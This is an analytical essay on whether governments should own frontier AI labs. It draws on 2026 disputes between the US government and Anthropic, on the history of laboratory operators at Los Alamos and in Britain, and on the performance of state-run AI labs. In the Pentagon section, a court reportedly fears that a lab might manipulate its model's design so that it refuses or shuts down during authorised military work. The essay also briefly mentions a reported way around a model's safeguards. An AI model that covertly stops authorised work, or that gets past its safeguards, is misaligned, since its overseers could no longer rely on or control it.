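Several countries could own a public lab together, so that no single president controlled it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI might lead to something like a world government, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to build it than for a company or a single state. The coalition would give each member a fixed share of the votes and set a date for replacing the arrangement. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* also favours a shared project, but warns that it might be bureaucratic, make worse decisions or concentrate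 power more than well-regulated private labs would. Nobody has built such an institution, so we don't know whether the member governments would restrain one another.

Governments can also gain much of this power without owning a lab. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns of a hypothetical abuse in which officials, under the secret rules for releasing models, give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

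### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The two biggest clashes between the American government and a private lab in 2026 give some idea of how a government might use its power and what public ownership would have changed.

In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic wouldn't agree, because it wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

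On 3 March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. He could have bought AI from another company instead. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By then, Trump had also told the whole government to stop using Anthropic, and Hegseth had barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

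Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that one of the laws Hegseth used gives an excluded supplier 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington for a review. Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March. Because Hegseth had also used a second law, the company brought a separate case in San Francisco.

At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust, because Anthropic might add new limits later. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a customer who distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

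The two courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the wider bans. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). It also thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

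On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider its case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

If a defence agency had built Claude, Hegseth could have ordered it to remove the two limits. The agency couldn't have sued its own department. Whistleblower law protects people who refuse to break the law, so it would have given little help to researchers who refused a lawful order they considered wrong. The Pentagon would not have worried about an unreliable supplier, and most of the public argument would not have happened.

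Other forms of ownership would have made it easier to refuse. A contractor running a government lab could have declined the work, at the risk of losing its contract. The board of a state-owned company could have kept refusing until the government replaced it.

An elected government arguably should have the last word on such limits, and it could still develop autonomous weapons after Anthropic refused to supply them, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic, though it said its agreement included similar limits. Congress could settle the question more democratically than either Hegseth or Amodei by passing a law on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which could bind the government whoever owned the lab.

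### The June withdrawal

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order didn't explain the danger in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

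The legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department can tell a company in a confidential letter that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules in the letter concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered foreigners from everywhere. It was also unclear whether a user who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export, since the user never gets the model itself.

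A court might have struck down the order. Just Security, a law and policy journal, had argued that courts would quickly block any compulsory licensing of AI models that no statute authorized. But Anthropic was about to go public and could not easily wait for a ruling, so it negotiated. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and Fable became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

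Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to let the government test future models before release and to assign research teams to its concerns. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed (Cybersecurity News, 2026). OpenAI seems to have learned from this. That same month, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then waited for approval before a wider launch in July.

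Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a clear and fair procedure. Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, called the result the worst kind of licensing system and suspected that the real motive was the dispute over military use. The Center for American Progress acknowledged that the restriction may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Because the government published so little of its evidence, outsiders can't tell which view is right.

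A government that owned Fable could have withdrawn it without using export law. It could also have acted faster and more precisely, for example by fixing the weakness while Americans kept using the model. But it might not have spotted the problem any sooner, because government testers had already spent weeks examining Fable's safeguards with Anthropic's testers before the launch. It might also have been slower to withdraw a model it had built and praised in public.

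If the lab had been state-run, the public would probably have heard only the government's side. Anthropic published its objections on the day it received the order, which let journalists and lawyers examine the government's reasons. The director of a state-run lab would probably be fired for doing that.

The confusion in June arose because there was no settled procedure, and Congress could create one for both public and private labs. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to be temporary, public and subject to court review, and perhaps for Congress to be able to overrule it. If officials ignored those rules, a private lab would have a good reason to sue them. A state-run lab generally couldn't sue its own government, so Congress would have to give that right to somebody else, such as the lab's customers.

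## What happened when laboratories changed owner or raced each other?

No government has nationalised a frontier AI lab, but governments have handed other research laboratories to private operators and taken them back. The nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos has had three operators since 2005, and two British laboratories have returned to state control after decades under contractors. There is also good evidence on companies that listed on the stock market, and on a race between a public project and a private firm to sequence the human genome.

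### Why a change of owner is better evidence

A laboratory that changes hands keeps its site, its task and most of its staff, so comparing it before and after the change avoids many selection effects. But governments usually replace an operator after something has gone wrong, and a very bad year tends to be followed by an ordinary one anyway. Suppose a laboratory averages ten serious accidents a year, but the number varies by luck from five to fifteen. If the government replaces the operator after a year with fifteen, accidents will probably fall the next year even if the new operator is no more careful.

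Budgets and rules may also change when a laboratory changes operator. Comparing it with a similar laboratory that kept its operator can help show how much those changes matter. If accidents fell by five at the first laboratory and by three at the second, the new operator probably accounts for about two of the five.

### Los Alamos under a for-profit operator

The US government has always owned Los Alamos, so its history is evidence about who should run a state-owned lab. The University of California ran it from 1943 until 2006. After a series of security and safety failures, and a shutdown of the whole laboratory in 2004, the Energy Department invited other bids. It chose Los Alamos National Security, a for-profit partnership between the university and three companies, including the construction firm Bechtel. Officials hoped the companies would bring better systems for finance, purchasing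 and safety.

The partnership that took over Los Alamos cost much more than the university had. The university's highest fee for running the laboratory was $7.65 million, in 1998, according to Lucibella and Levine in *It's a Bumpy Ride to Private Management for Los Alamos, Livermore*. The partnership received $63 million in 2008 and $72 million in 2009. It also paid New Mexico between $74 million and $91 million a year under a tax on business receipts that didn't apply to the university, a public body. The tax left less money for research, but it wasn't a loss to the public as a whole because the money moved from one government to another.

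Hart and colleagues' model predicts that costs are always lower under a private owner, but it assumes that the owner keeps whatever he saves. The partnership that ran Los Alamos, an apparent counterexample, had little reason to economise because the government reimbursed its costs and paid it a fee on top. The fee did give it a reason to follow rules. A senior manager told Lucibella and Levine that the Energy Department had plenty of regulations about running conferences and buying bottled water but none about science, and that the annual contract rewarded compliance.

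Outsiders also learned less about how the laboratory was doing. From 2009 the operators of Los Alamos and Livermore, another weapons laboratory, replaced public evaluations of more than fifty pages with one-page summaries, citing proprietary information. Full reports have since returned, with redactions, such as the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) on the present operator of Los Alamos. (The administration is the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories.)

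### Who left, and who was unhappy

Most of the staff stayed. Physics Today's *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab* (2006) reported that about 95 per cent of them had responded to the new operator's job offers by May 2006. But some people had probably left before the handover because they saw it coming, and a retention figure that starts on that day leaves them out. The student newspaper Daily Nexus reported that university leaders and congressional representatives visited Los Alamos in 2005 to ask employees not to retire until they knew who had won the contract. A frontier lab could lose people in the same way while politicians were still debating whether to nationalise it.

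A Los Alamos scientist told the committee behind the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) that about 4 per cent of the staff left each year in later years. That implies a two-year retention of about 92 per cent, which is higher than at most AI companies. The figure probably excludes people who took money to leave. Los Alamos shed 431 employees that way in 2008, according to ENR's *Los Alamos reduces workforce in wake of plutonium project hold*, and another 557 in 2012, which managers attributed to a 16 per cent budget cut (Physics Today, *LANL sheds 557 employees*, 2012).

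Livermore passed from the university to a similar partnership in 2007 and had a much harder time. Its workforce fell from about 9,000 to 7,000 between 2006 and 2008, as it laid off about 440 people and almost 1,500 more accepted buyouts. Its spokeswoman blamed the new contract's costs, a smaller budget, inflation and rising medical bills.

Morale at Los Alamos was already poor before the management changed. Physics Today's *Missing magazines highlight staff distrust of Los Alamos management* (2005) describes a laboratory at odds with its director, who had shut it down and accused its scientists of a "cowboy culture". *New Management Tackles Difficult Problems at Los Alamos* (Tretkoff, 2006) reports that several months after the handover, some managers thought morale was improving, but a semi-retired physicist disagreed. Another physicist had noticed more managers but otherwise much the same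 research environment, and he still wouldn't have advised a young scientist to join the laboratory.

### Gusterson's critique and the reply

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who has studied American weapons scientists since 1987, thinks for-profit management seriously harmed Los Alamos. But in *The assault on Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2011), he says the decline began well before the lab changed hands, in 1999, when officials overreacted to the case of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist who had copied secret computer codes. Prosecutors eventually dropped 58 of the 59 charges against Lee. By then FBI agents had given other scientists lie-detector tests, and a senior warhead designer was spending his time stamping "secret" on the second-to-last page of his reports in case the last page fell off. Gusterson believes that a heavy-handed director made things worse, and that the company that later took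 over cared more about bonuses than about science.

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined the complaint about fees and agreed that the new contracts had left less money for research. But when it asked dozens of scientists and engineers for examples of fees distorting scientific decisions, nobody gave any. Sandia, a third weapons laboratory, also had many of the worst problems, even though its contract hadn't changed. The committee therefore blamed the government's growing control over details, such as who could take a computer home.

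Sandia is a useful comparison, but companies had run it since 1949, so if for-profit management harms laboratories, it may have been harming Sandia all along. A better test would be whether conditions worsened faster at Los Alamos than at Sandia after 2006, but the committee had no figures on that.

The committee released its findings in February 2012, and Gusterson (2012) replied the same month in *Weapons labs and the inconvenient truth*. He pointed out that the committee had relied on scientists' personal testimony when it blamed the government but dismissed the same kind of testimony about Bechtel. This seems a fair criticism. He also argued that steady turnover proves little in a deep recession, when unhappy people have few other jobs to move to. A Livermore manager had told him that scientists were staying but no longer working late.

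Gusterson's strongest figure is a 43 per cent fall in Livermore's peer-reviewed articles, from 1,400 in 2005 to 800 in 2010. Livermore had also lost about 22 per cent of its staff, so articles per employee fell by roughly 27 per cent, which is still a large drop. We can't tell how much of this came from the new managers and how much from the budget cuts. The committee put the extra cost of the new contracts at around $100 million a year for each laboratory, while Gusterson put it at $275 million for Los Alamos alone.

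### Safety under three operators

The government had hired the partnership largely to improve safety and management, but by 2015 officials had given up on it. The contract could have lasted until 2026, but they let it expire in 2018. Tyler Przybylek, the contract's main author, told Physics Today's *What went wrong with the Los Alamos contract?* (2016) that the fee had led to closer supervision, because officials felt they had to justify paying it. A former director complained that industry hadn't sent its best people and that none of them saw a career at the laboratory. Another former official said the scientists soon realised they could wait the newcomers out. Researchers at a nationalised AI lab might also wait out officials on short postings.

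The next operator, Triad, still includes the University of California but has no for-profit members. Even so, GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2022), an audit for Congress, shows that the maximum fee fell only from 2.5 to 2.275 per cent of costs. Triad could earn about $48 million a year, several times what the university used to get.

| Operator of Los Alamos | Annual fee | Serious safety problems |
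|---|---|---|
| University of California, 1943–2006 | Under $10 million | 16 accidents that required investigation in 2003–05, and a shutdown of the whole laboratory in 2004 |
| Los Alamos National Security, 2006–2018 | $72 million in 2009, about $42 million in 2014 | Main plutonium facility suspended work from 2013 to 2017; a waste drum burst in an underground store in 2014; an electrical accident injured nine people in 2015 |
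| Triad, since 2018 | Up to about $48 million | A flood in a nuclear facility, several injuries, and burning material in a waste drum in 2021 |

Triad has improved how staff report and analyse hazards, according to GAO. But federal officials said that some plutonium operations still put efficiency ahead of safety, and the burning drum suggested that the laboratory hadn't fully learned from the one that burst in 2014. The officials also said Triad had made progress in stabilising the workforce but was struggling to recruit people to such a remote place. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) found that, across all the weapons contractors, staff left at rates comparable to the government's between 2018 and 2022.

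Other things changed at Los Alamos when Triad, a non-profit, took over in 2018. The new contract had a clause on safety culture and a maximum term of ten years instead of twenty, according to GAO's *Review of the National Nuclear Security Administration Report on the Los Alamos* (2019). The government was also asking Los Alamos to make far more plutonium weapon parts, which meant more dangerous work, new buildings and many new staff.

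Los Alamos has had safety problems under all three operators, while Livermore avoided accidents of this kind under a nearly identical for-profit contract. The work and the staff's habits therefore seem to matter more than who holds the contract. If frontier AI labs are similar, a government that took one over would inherit any problems in its safety culture.

### Two British laboratories return to the state

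Britain has removed the contractor altogether at two laboratories. One is the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards and was run by the outsourcing company Serco from 1995. In November 2012 the science minister, David Willetts, decided not to renew the contract. He thought the laboratory offered opportunities that would be hard to pursue under the existing arrangement, according to Times Higher Education's *Minister eyes postgraduate plan for national lab* (2012). Willetts (2014) later said the aim was to strengthen both fundamental research and work with business.

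These reasons had more to do with what the laboratory might become than with anything Serco had done wrong. Serco's *National Physical Laboratory contract extension* (2014) says the company was extremely proud of its record. A separate contract for the laboratory's new buildings, with a company Serco jointly owned, had failed expensively. But the National Audit Office's *The termination of the PFI contract for the National Physical Laboratory* concluded that the department had stopped the construction problems from damaging the science.

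Around the start of 2015 the government took back the laboratory's operating company, and the staff, including more than 500 scientists and engineers, became government employees again, according to IMechE, the engineers' institution. This could have been a good test of whether researchers leave when the state becomes their employer, but the government doesn't seem to have published a comparison of turnover, pay or research output before and after. Any such comparison would also have to allow for the universities of Strathclyde and Surrey, which joined as partners at the same time, and for a new training centre for doctoral students.

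The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs and makes Britain's nuclear warheads, had private operators from 1993. The last was a consortium of Lockheed Martin, Serco and Jacobs Engineering, whose 25-year contract began in 1999. The Ministry of Defence ended the contract early and took full ownership in July 2021. The defence secretary, Wallace (2020), acknowledged that the old arrangement had brought stability. His reasons for the change were a simpler relationship, more agility in managing the deterrent, and value for money, as quoted in Civil Service World's *Government brings nuclear warheads in house to enable investment in technology*.

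His reasons resemble Hart and colleagues' argument about the cost of renegotiating with a contractor whenever a government's needs change. An AI lab's work changes even faster than a warhead factory's, so the argument might also apply to a lab that worked mainly for the government. It would be much less relevant to one that mostly served the public.

AWE is easier to interpret than the physics laboratory in one respect, because the same company, AWE plc, ran the sites before and after the change of owner. But the company also got a new chair and board, whose recruitment UKGI's *Atomic Weapons Establishment* describes, and in 2022 the government guaranteed its pension scheme. That guarantee might persuade an engineer to stay whoever owned the company. *No Go for GOCO*, from the defence think tank RUSI, said at the time that the old model's flaws were clear but that public ownership didn't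 guarantee improvement. There still seems to be no published measurement that would settle the question.

Within about three years of each other, the American and British governments both replaced for-profit operators of nuclear weapons laboratories. The American government brought in non-profits, while the British government took over the work itself. Both were disappointed with the previous operators, or at least wanted more control. These changes are better evidence of what governments prefer than of which arrangement produces better research.

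### What happens to inventors when a company lists its shares

AI companies can also change owners by selling shares on the stock market, as Anthropic did in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. Economists call this "going public", although it doesn't mean government ownership. It usually replaces a few patient investors with many who can sell at any time.

Comparing firms before and after listing would be misleading here too, because firms may list just after a breakthrough, when their next inventions are bound to look worse. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, therefore compared firms that completed a listing with firms that applied and then withdrew. Weaker firms may be more likely to withdraw, so he also used movements in the NASDAQ stock index in the period after each firm applied. A fall in the market makes firms more likely to withdraw, but a brief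 fall probably has little effect on how inventive they are five years later.

Suppose 90 per cent of firms complete their listing when the market rises after they apply, and 70 per cent when it falls. Years later, patents average 6.4 citations across all the firms that saw a rise and 7.2 across all those that saw a fall. If the market's movement affected citations only by changing how many firms listed, the extra 20 percentage points of listings caused the whole difference of 0.8. Listing therefore reduced a firm's citations by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4 per patent. A firm that stayed private would average 10, so this is a fall of 40 per cent.

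The preceding numbers are invented, but Bernstein found a similar fall in a study of nearly 2,000 companies. Patent quality at newly listed firms had dropped by about 40 per cent after five years, while firms that withdrew their plans to list carried on much as before, according to Stanford GSB (2013), the business school where he worked. In a 2011 draft, Bernstein put the fall in novelty at 50 per cent, so the size depends on the version and the measure.

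Inventors were also about 18 per cent more likely to leave after a listing, according to Dworin's summary of the research. If 10 in every 100 would have left anyway, about 12 left after a listing. Two extra departures could hardly reduce quality by 40 per cent unless those two inventors were extraordinary, and Bernstein found that the inventors who stayed also did less original work. But listed firms also hired new inventors and bought inventions from outside.

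Early employees may leave because they suddenly become rich. That should worry Anthropic more than most companies. Its founders' votes may protect it from impatient shareholders, but they can't stop a researcher with $10 million from leaving to start a company. The fall in originality may matter less for training the next model, where Aghion and colleagues' theory favours directing researchers closely. It would do more damage to speculative work, including some safety research.

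Patents are an imperfect guide to AI research, though, because labs keep many of their best ideas secret. A stock market listing also brings in money, new managers and disclosure rules at the same time, and Bernstein's method measures the effect of all the changes together.

His findings imply a problem for nationalisation. A government that bought a lab at full price would make the staff as rich as a stock market listing would, and would also remove the shares that gave them a reason to stay. Confiscation would avoid the windfall but would probably drive people out faster.

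### The race to sequence the human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read all of human DNA within 15 years for about $3 billion. American government agencies and a British charity, the Wellcome Trust, paid for most of it. Much of the work took place at universities and independent institutes, so it was a public project but not a state-run lab. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon called Celera, would do the job in three years for about $300 million.

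The public project responded by moving its deadline from 2005 to 2003 and promising a rough draft sooner. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project completed its sequence in April 2003. Competition seems to have saved a couple of years, but part of that gain must have come from faster sequencing machines, which both sides began using at about the same time.

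The public project's $3 billion was about ten times what Celera spent, but it also covered genetic maps, new technology and sequencing the DNA of simpler organisms. The two groups used different methods, as NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* notes, and Celera could add the public project's data to its own for free. Public scientists posted new sequences online within 24 hours, while Celera charged companies for access to its database and restricted what other users could do with the data.

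Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured how those restrictions affected later research. Celera's rights over the genes it sequenced first lasted for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them again and they became free to use. She compared these genes with others that were in the public domain from the start, and estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent. The gap persisted after the restrictions ended.

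Another possible explanation is that the public project sequenced the most medically promising genes first, leaving Celera with genes that scientists would have studied less anyway. Williams checked her result with several methods and kept finding a reduction, which makes this explanation less likely.

Celera's customers did get some genes earlier, so we have to weigh the restrictions against that head start. Suppose scientists publish ten studies a year on a gene that is free to use. Over ten years, a free gene that appears two years late would lead to 80 studies, while one that is available at once but attracts 25 per cent less research throughout would lead to 75. In this example, the head start would have to be longer than two and a half years for the restricted gene to lead to more studies, and Celera's restrictions lasted two years at most. The calculation leaves out Celera's other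 contribution, which was to speed up the public project's work on all the remaining genes.

The genome race is better evidence for a public AI lab that competes with private ones than for a state monopoly. Competition from Celera probably sped up the public project, and without that project Celera could have charged for access to its genes for much more than two years. But taxpayers paid to sequence some genes that Celera had already sequenced, and a public AI lab would likewise spend billions of dollars training models similar to existing ones.

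The public project also raced without becoming secretive, unlike the Manhattan Project. It could publish everything because a gene sequence is fairly harmless and its scientists could correct mistakes made in a hurry. But nobody can recall a frontier model with strong hacking abilities once people have downloaded it. A public AI lab might therefore have to keep its most capable models private for the same reasons a company would, and other researchers would then lose much of the benefit that Williams measured.

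## How have existing state-run AI labs performed?

No state-run AI lab has kept pace with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for long, although the Human Genome Project did keep pace with its private rival. Most state-run AI labs haven't tried to match these companies. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models and doesn't train frontier ones, and several other state labs mainly aim to serve a language with few speakers or give scientists a model they can examine in detail.

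The table covers eight organisations that governments own or mainly fund. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and "70B" in a name means about 70 billion of them.

| Lab | Owner or main funder | Notable model | Compared with the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII), Abu Dhabi | The emirate's research council | Falcon 180B, September 2023, trained on up to 4,096 rented chips | Briefly among the best open models, but behind GPT-4; TII has since made mostly small or specialised models |
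| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), Abu Dhabi | The emirate's government | K2-Horizon, September 2026 | Close to strong open models, well behind the best closed ones |
| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Beijing's city government and the science ministry | Wu Dao 2.0, June 2021 | Ten times as many parameters as GPT-3; private Chinese firms have since overtaken it |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai's city government | Intern-S1, July 2025 | Strong on scientific tasks, but built on an Alibaba model |
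| Sber, a Russian bank | The state holds half the shares plus one | GigaChat Ultra, November 2025 | Aimed mainly at Russian speakers; behind the American and Chinese leaders |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | Apertus 70B, September 2025, trained for about 6 million chip-hours | Well behind |
| ALIA, Spain | The government, through the Barcelona Supercomputing Center | ALIA-40B, January 2025 | Well behind |
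| AI Singapore | The government, which put S$70 million into a language-model programme | SEA-LION v4, 2025 | Built on Google and Alibaba models, with extra training in the region's languages |

Sber is a state-owned company with its own payroll and many private shareholders. TII is a government research institute, and the rest are universities, research centres or non-profits funded mostly by public money. None is run by a contractor, as Los Alamos is, so their results don't show how an AI lab run that way would perform. Sber probably has the most freedom over pay, but it is a poor test of state ownership because sanctions stop it from legally buying the best American chips.

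Staff numbers are hard to compare too. More than 800 researchers take part in the Swiss programme behind Apertus, but they are academics at over ten institutions, and most have other work. We have no retention rates for any of the eight labs, only reports of a few well-known departures.

### Abu Dhabi's two labs

Abu Dhabi has twice come closest to the frontier. In 2023 TII's Falcon models reached the top of a widely used ranking of open models. But TII had in effect hired much of its expertise from abroad and couldn't keep all of it. Several of Falcon's engineers worked for LightOn, a French company, and three of them founded a start-up, Adaptive ML, that same year.

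TII has since given up the race for the largest models. In October 2026 it launched three Arabic models (Al Bayan, *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية*, 2026). *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduces one of them, a model for the Emirati dialect and culture.

MBZUAI's model-building institute dates only from May 2025. It has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi, so it can hire people who don't want to move to the Gulf (Cornelißen, *K2 Horizon*, 2026). Its largest model scored 47 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 30 points more than its predecessor. That is very fast progress, but the model was still at least 15 points behind three models from private labs. A new Meta model scored 62 that same week and came third, behind two of Anthropic's (24/7 Wall St., *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships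 Its Weights Free*, 2026).

The gap with private labs varies a lot by task. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that its model beat one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, launched only a few months earlier, on a test of using software tools and came close to another version. Its model's main weakness was expert-level science.

### Who owns the computers

Governments used to own most of the world's best computers for AI. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 systems and found that companies' share of total performance rose from under 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15. (Some systems have both kinds of owner.)

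The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of existing AI computing power. Companies publish less about their machines than governments do, so the real shift was probably larger.

The performance of the best public machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, while that of the best company machines grew by a factor of 2.7. At those rates, the ratio of company to public performance doubles about every two years.

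| Machine | Owner | Approximate hardware cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, the leader in 2019 | US Department of Energy | $200 million | Far below the other two |
| El Capitan, the largest known public machine in early 2025 | US Department of Energy | $600 million | 22% of Colossus |
| Colossus, the leader in early 2025 | xAI | $7 billion | 100% |

The Energy Department seems to have got good value from El Capitan, which has over a fifth of Colossus's performance for about a twelfth of the price. Pilz and colleagues note that public projects often get bigger discounts, though their cost estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. The department mainly uses El Capitan to simulate nuclear weapons, so an AI lab couldn't use much of it. Governments have fallen behind mostly because they spend much less.

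Britain's public computing capacity also lags well behind that of private labs. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The government plans a £750 million national supercomputer for 2030, but private machines will be much larger by then.

European countries have also split their public AI resources among separate projects. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) lists separate models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and Norwegian, all trained mainly with public resources. Tan, Vincent and colleagues support public AI, but they think this split left no single project with enough computing power to reach the frontier. European projects are now moving towards models that cover many languages at once.

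A state lab doesn't have to own its computers, though. TII trained Falcon 180B on chips rented from Amazon. A rich government could get around the shortage the same way, as long as cloud companies had spare capacity and were willing to rent it to a competitor.

### How much does computing power explain?

We can estimate how much arithmetic a training run took from two published numbers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), training takes about six operations per active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. So:

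operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which makes them much cheaper to train. K2-Horizon's largest version has 375 billion parameters but uses about 23.6 billion per token.

| Model | Lab | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | TII (state) | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
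| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (private) | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities (state) | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 375B | MBZUAI (state) | September 2026 | 23.6 billion | 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek is a private Chinese lab whose models surprised the industry at the start of 2025. Nine months later, the Swiss team produced a much weaker model using nearly twice as much computation as DeepSeek had, so a shortage of computing power for the final training run can't explain the difference.

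Several other things could explain the gap between DeepSeek's model and the Swiss one. DeepSeek's design got more out of each computing operation, and DeepSeek probably had more computers to spare for experiments before the final training run. The Swiss team left out text whose owners had objected to its use, and did less of the later training that teaches a model to reason and use tools. Some of these differences come from experience, which a government can't get by buying more chips.

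K2-Horizon suggests that a state lab can make up much of this. Training it took less than half as much computation as training Apertus, but its developers had another year of published research to learn from and borrowed part of its design from DeepSeek. About 10 trillion of its training tokens were also synthetic (written by AI models), and the table doesn't include the computation used to produce them.

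Computing power probably explains much of the gap between state labs and the leading American companies, but much less of the gap between state labs and DeepSeek. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025, about 200 times as many as K2-Horizon took a year later. A government that bought the computers without hiring experienced people might spend far more than Apertus cost and get a model that performs about as well.

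### State and private labs in China

China's state labs and private firms can be compared more fairly than those in most countries, because both recruit from the same universities, often in the same cities, and American export controls restrict the chips that both can buy.

The state was ahead in 2021, when BAAI's Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, was the largest language model anyone had announced, although size was a poor guide to quality. Since then private firms, of which Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are the best known, have made China's best open models. Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1 on one of Alibaba's models.

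Tang Jie, who led BAAI's Wu Dao project, is also a founder of Zhipu, a private company, and Yang Zhilin, who contributed to the project, founded Moonshot in 2023. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is now one of the models that MBZUAI compares with K2-Horizon. If BAAI aimed to keep the best researchers, its record looks bad, but Beijing got several strong companies out of one public project, which looks quite good for the city.

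The labs are still hard to compare because they have different jobs. Shanghai's concentrates on AI for science, and BAAI has put much of its effort into tools and data that other labs use. Officials may have deliberately left building the best general model to companies. If so, the state labs' lower scores reflect the work they were assigned as well as state ownership.

### The national fund's stake in DeepSeek

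State and private labs in China are also becoming harder to tell apart. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, describes how much of the country's technology sector now depends on state-backed investors. DeepSeek used to be an exception, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund.

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion). Its founder, Liang, put in 20 billion yuan himself, which kept him in control (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). He had repeatedly told investors that he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

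China's national AI investment fund put only 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek. Another fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 per cent of the lab, according to a stock-exchange filing by a luggage company that had invested in that fund. That price values DeepSeek at about 351 billion yuan (AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026)), so 1 billion yuan would buy about 0.3 per cent.

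Every outside investor except the national fund had to put its money into an entity that Liang holds, give up its votes, and keep its shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The fund's 0.3 per cent stake is too small to outvote anybody, so the exemption probably matters more as a sign of rank than as a means of control.

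In October DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan. The national fund again put in 1 billion, but this time other state-owned companies joined it, including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life. State investors supplied about 27 per cent of the money, up from 2 per cent in June.

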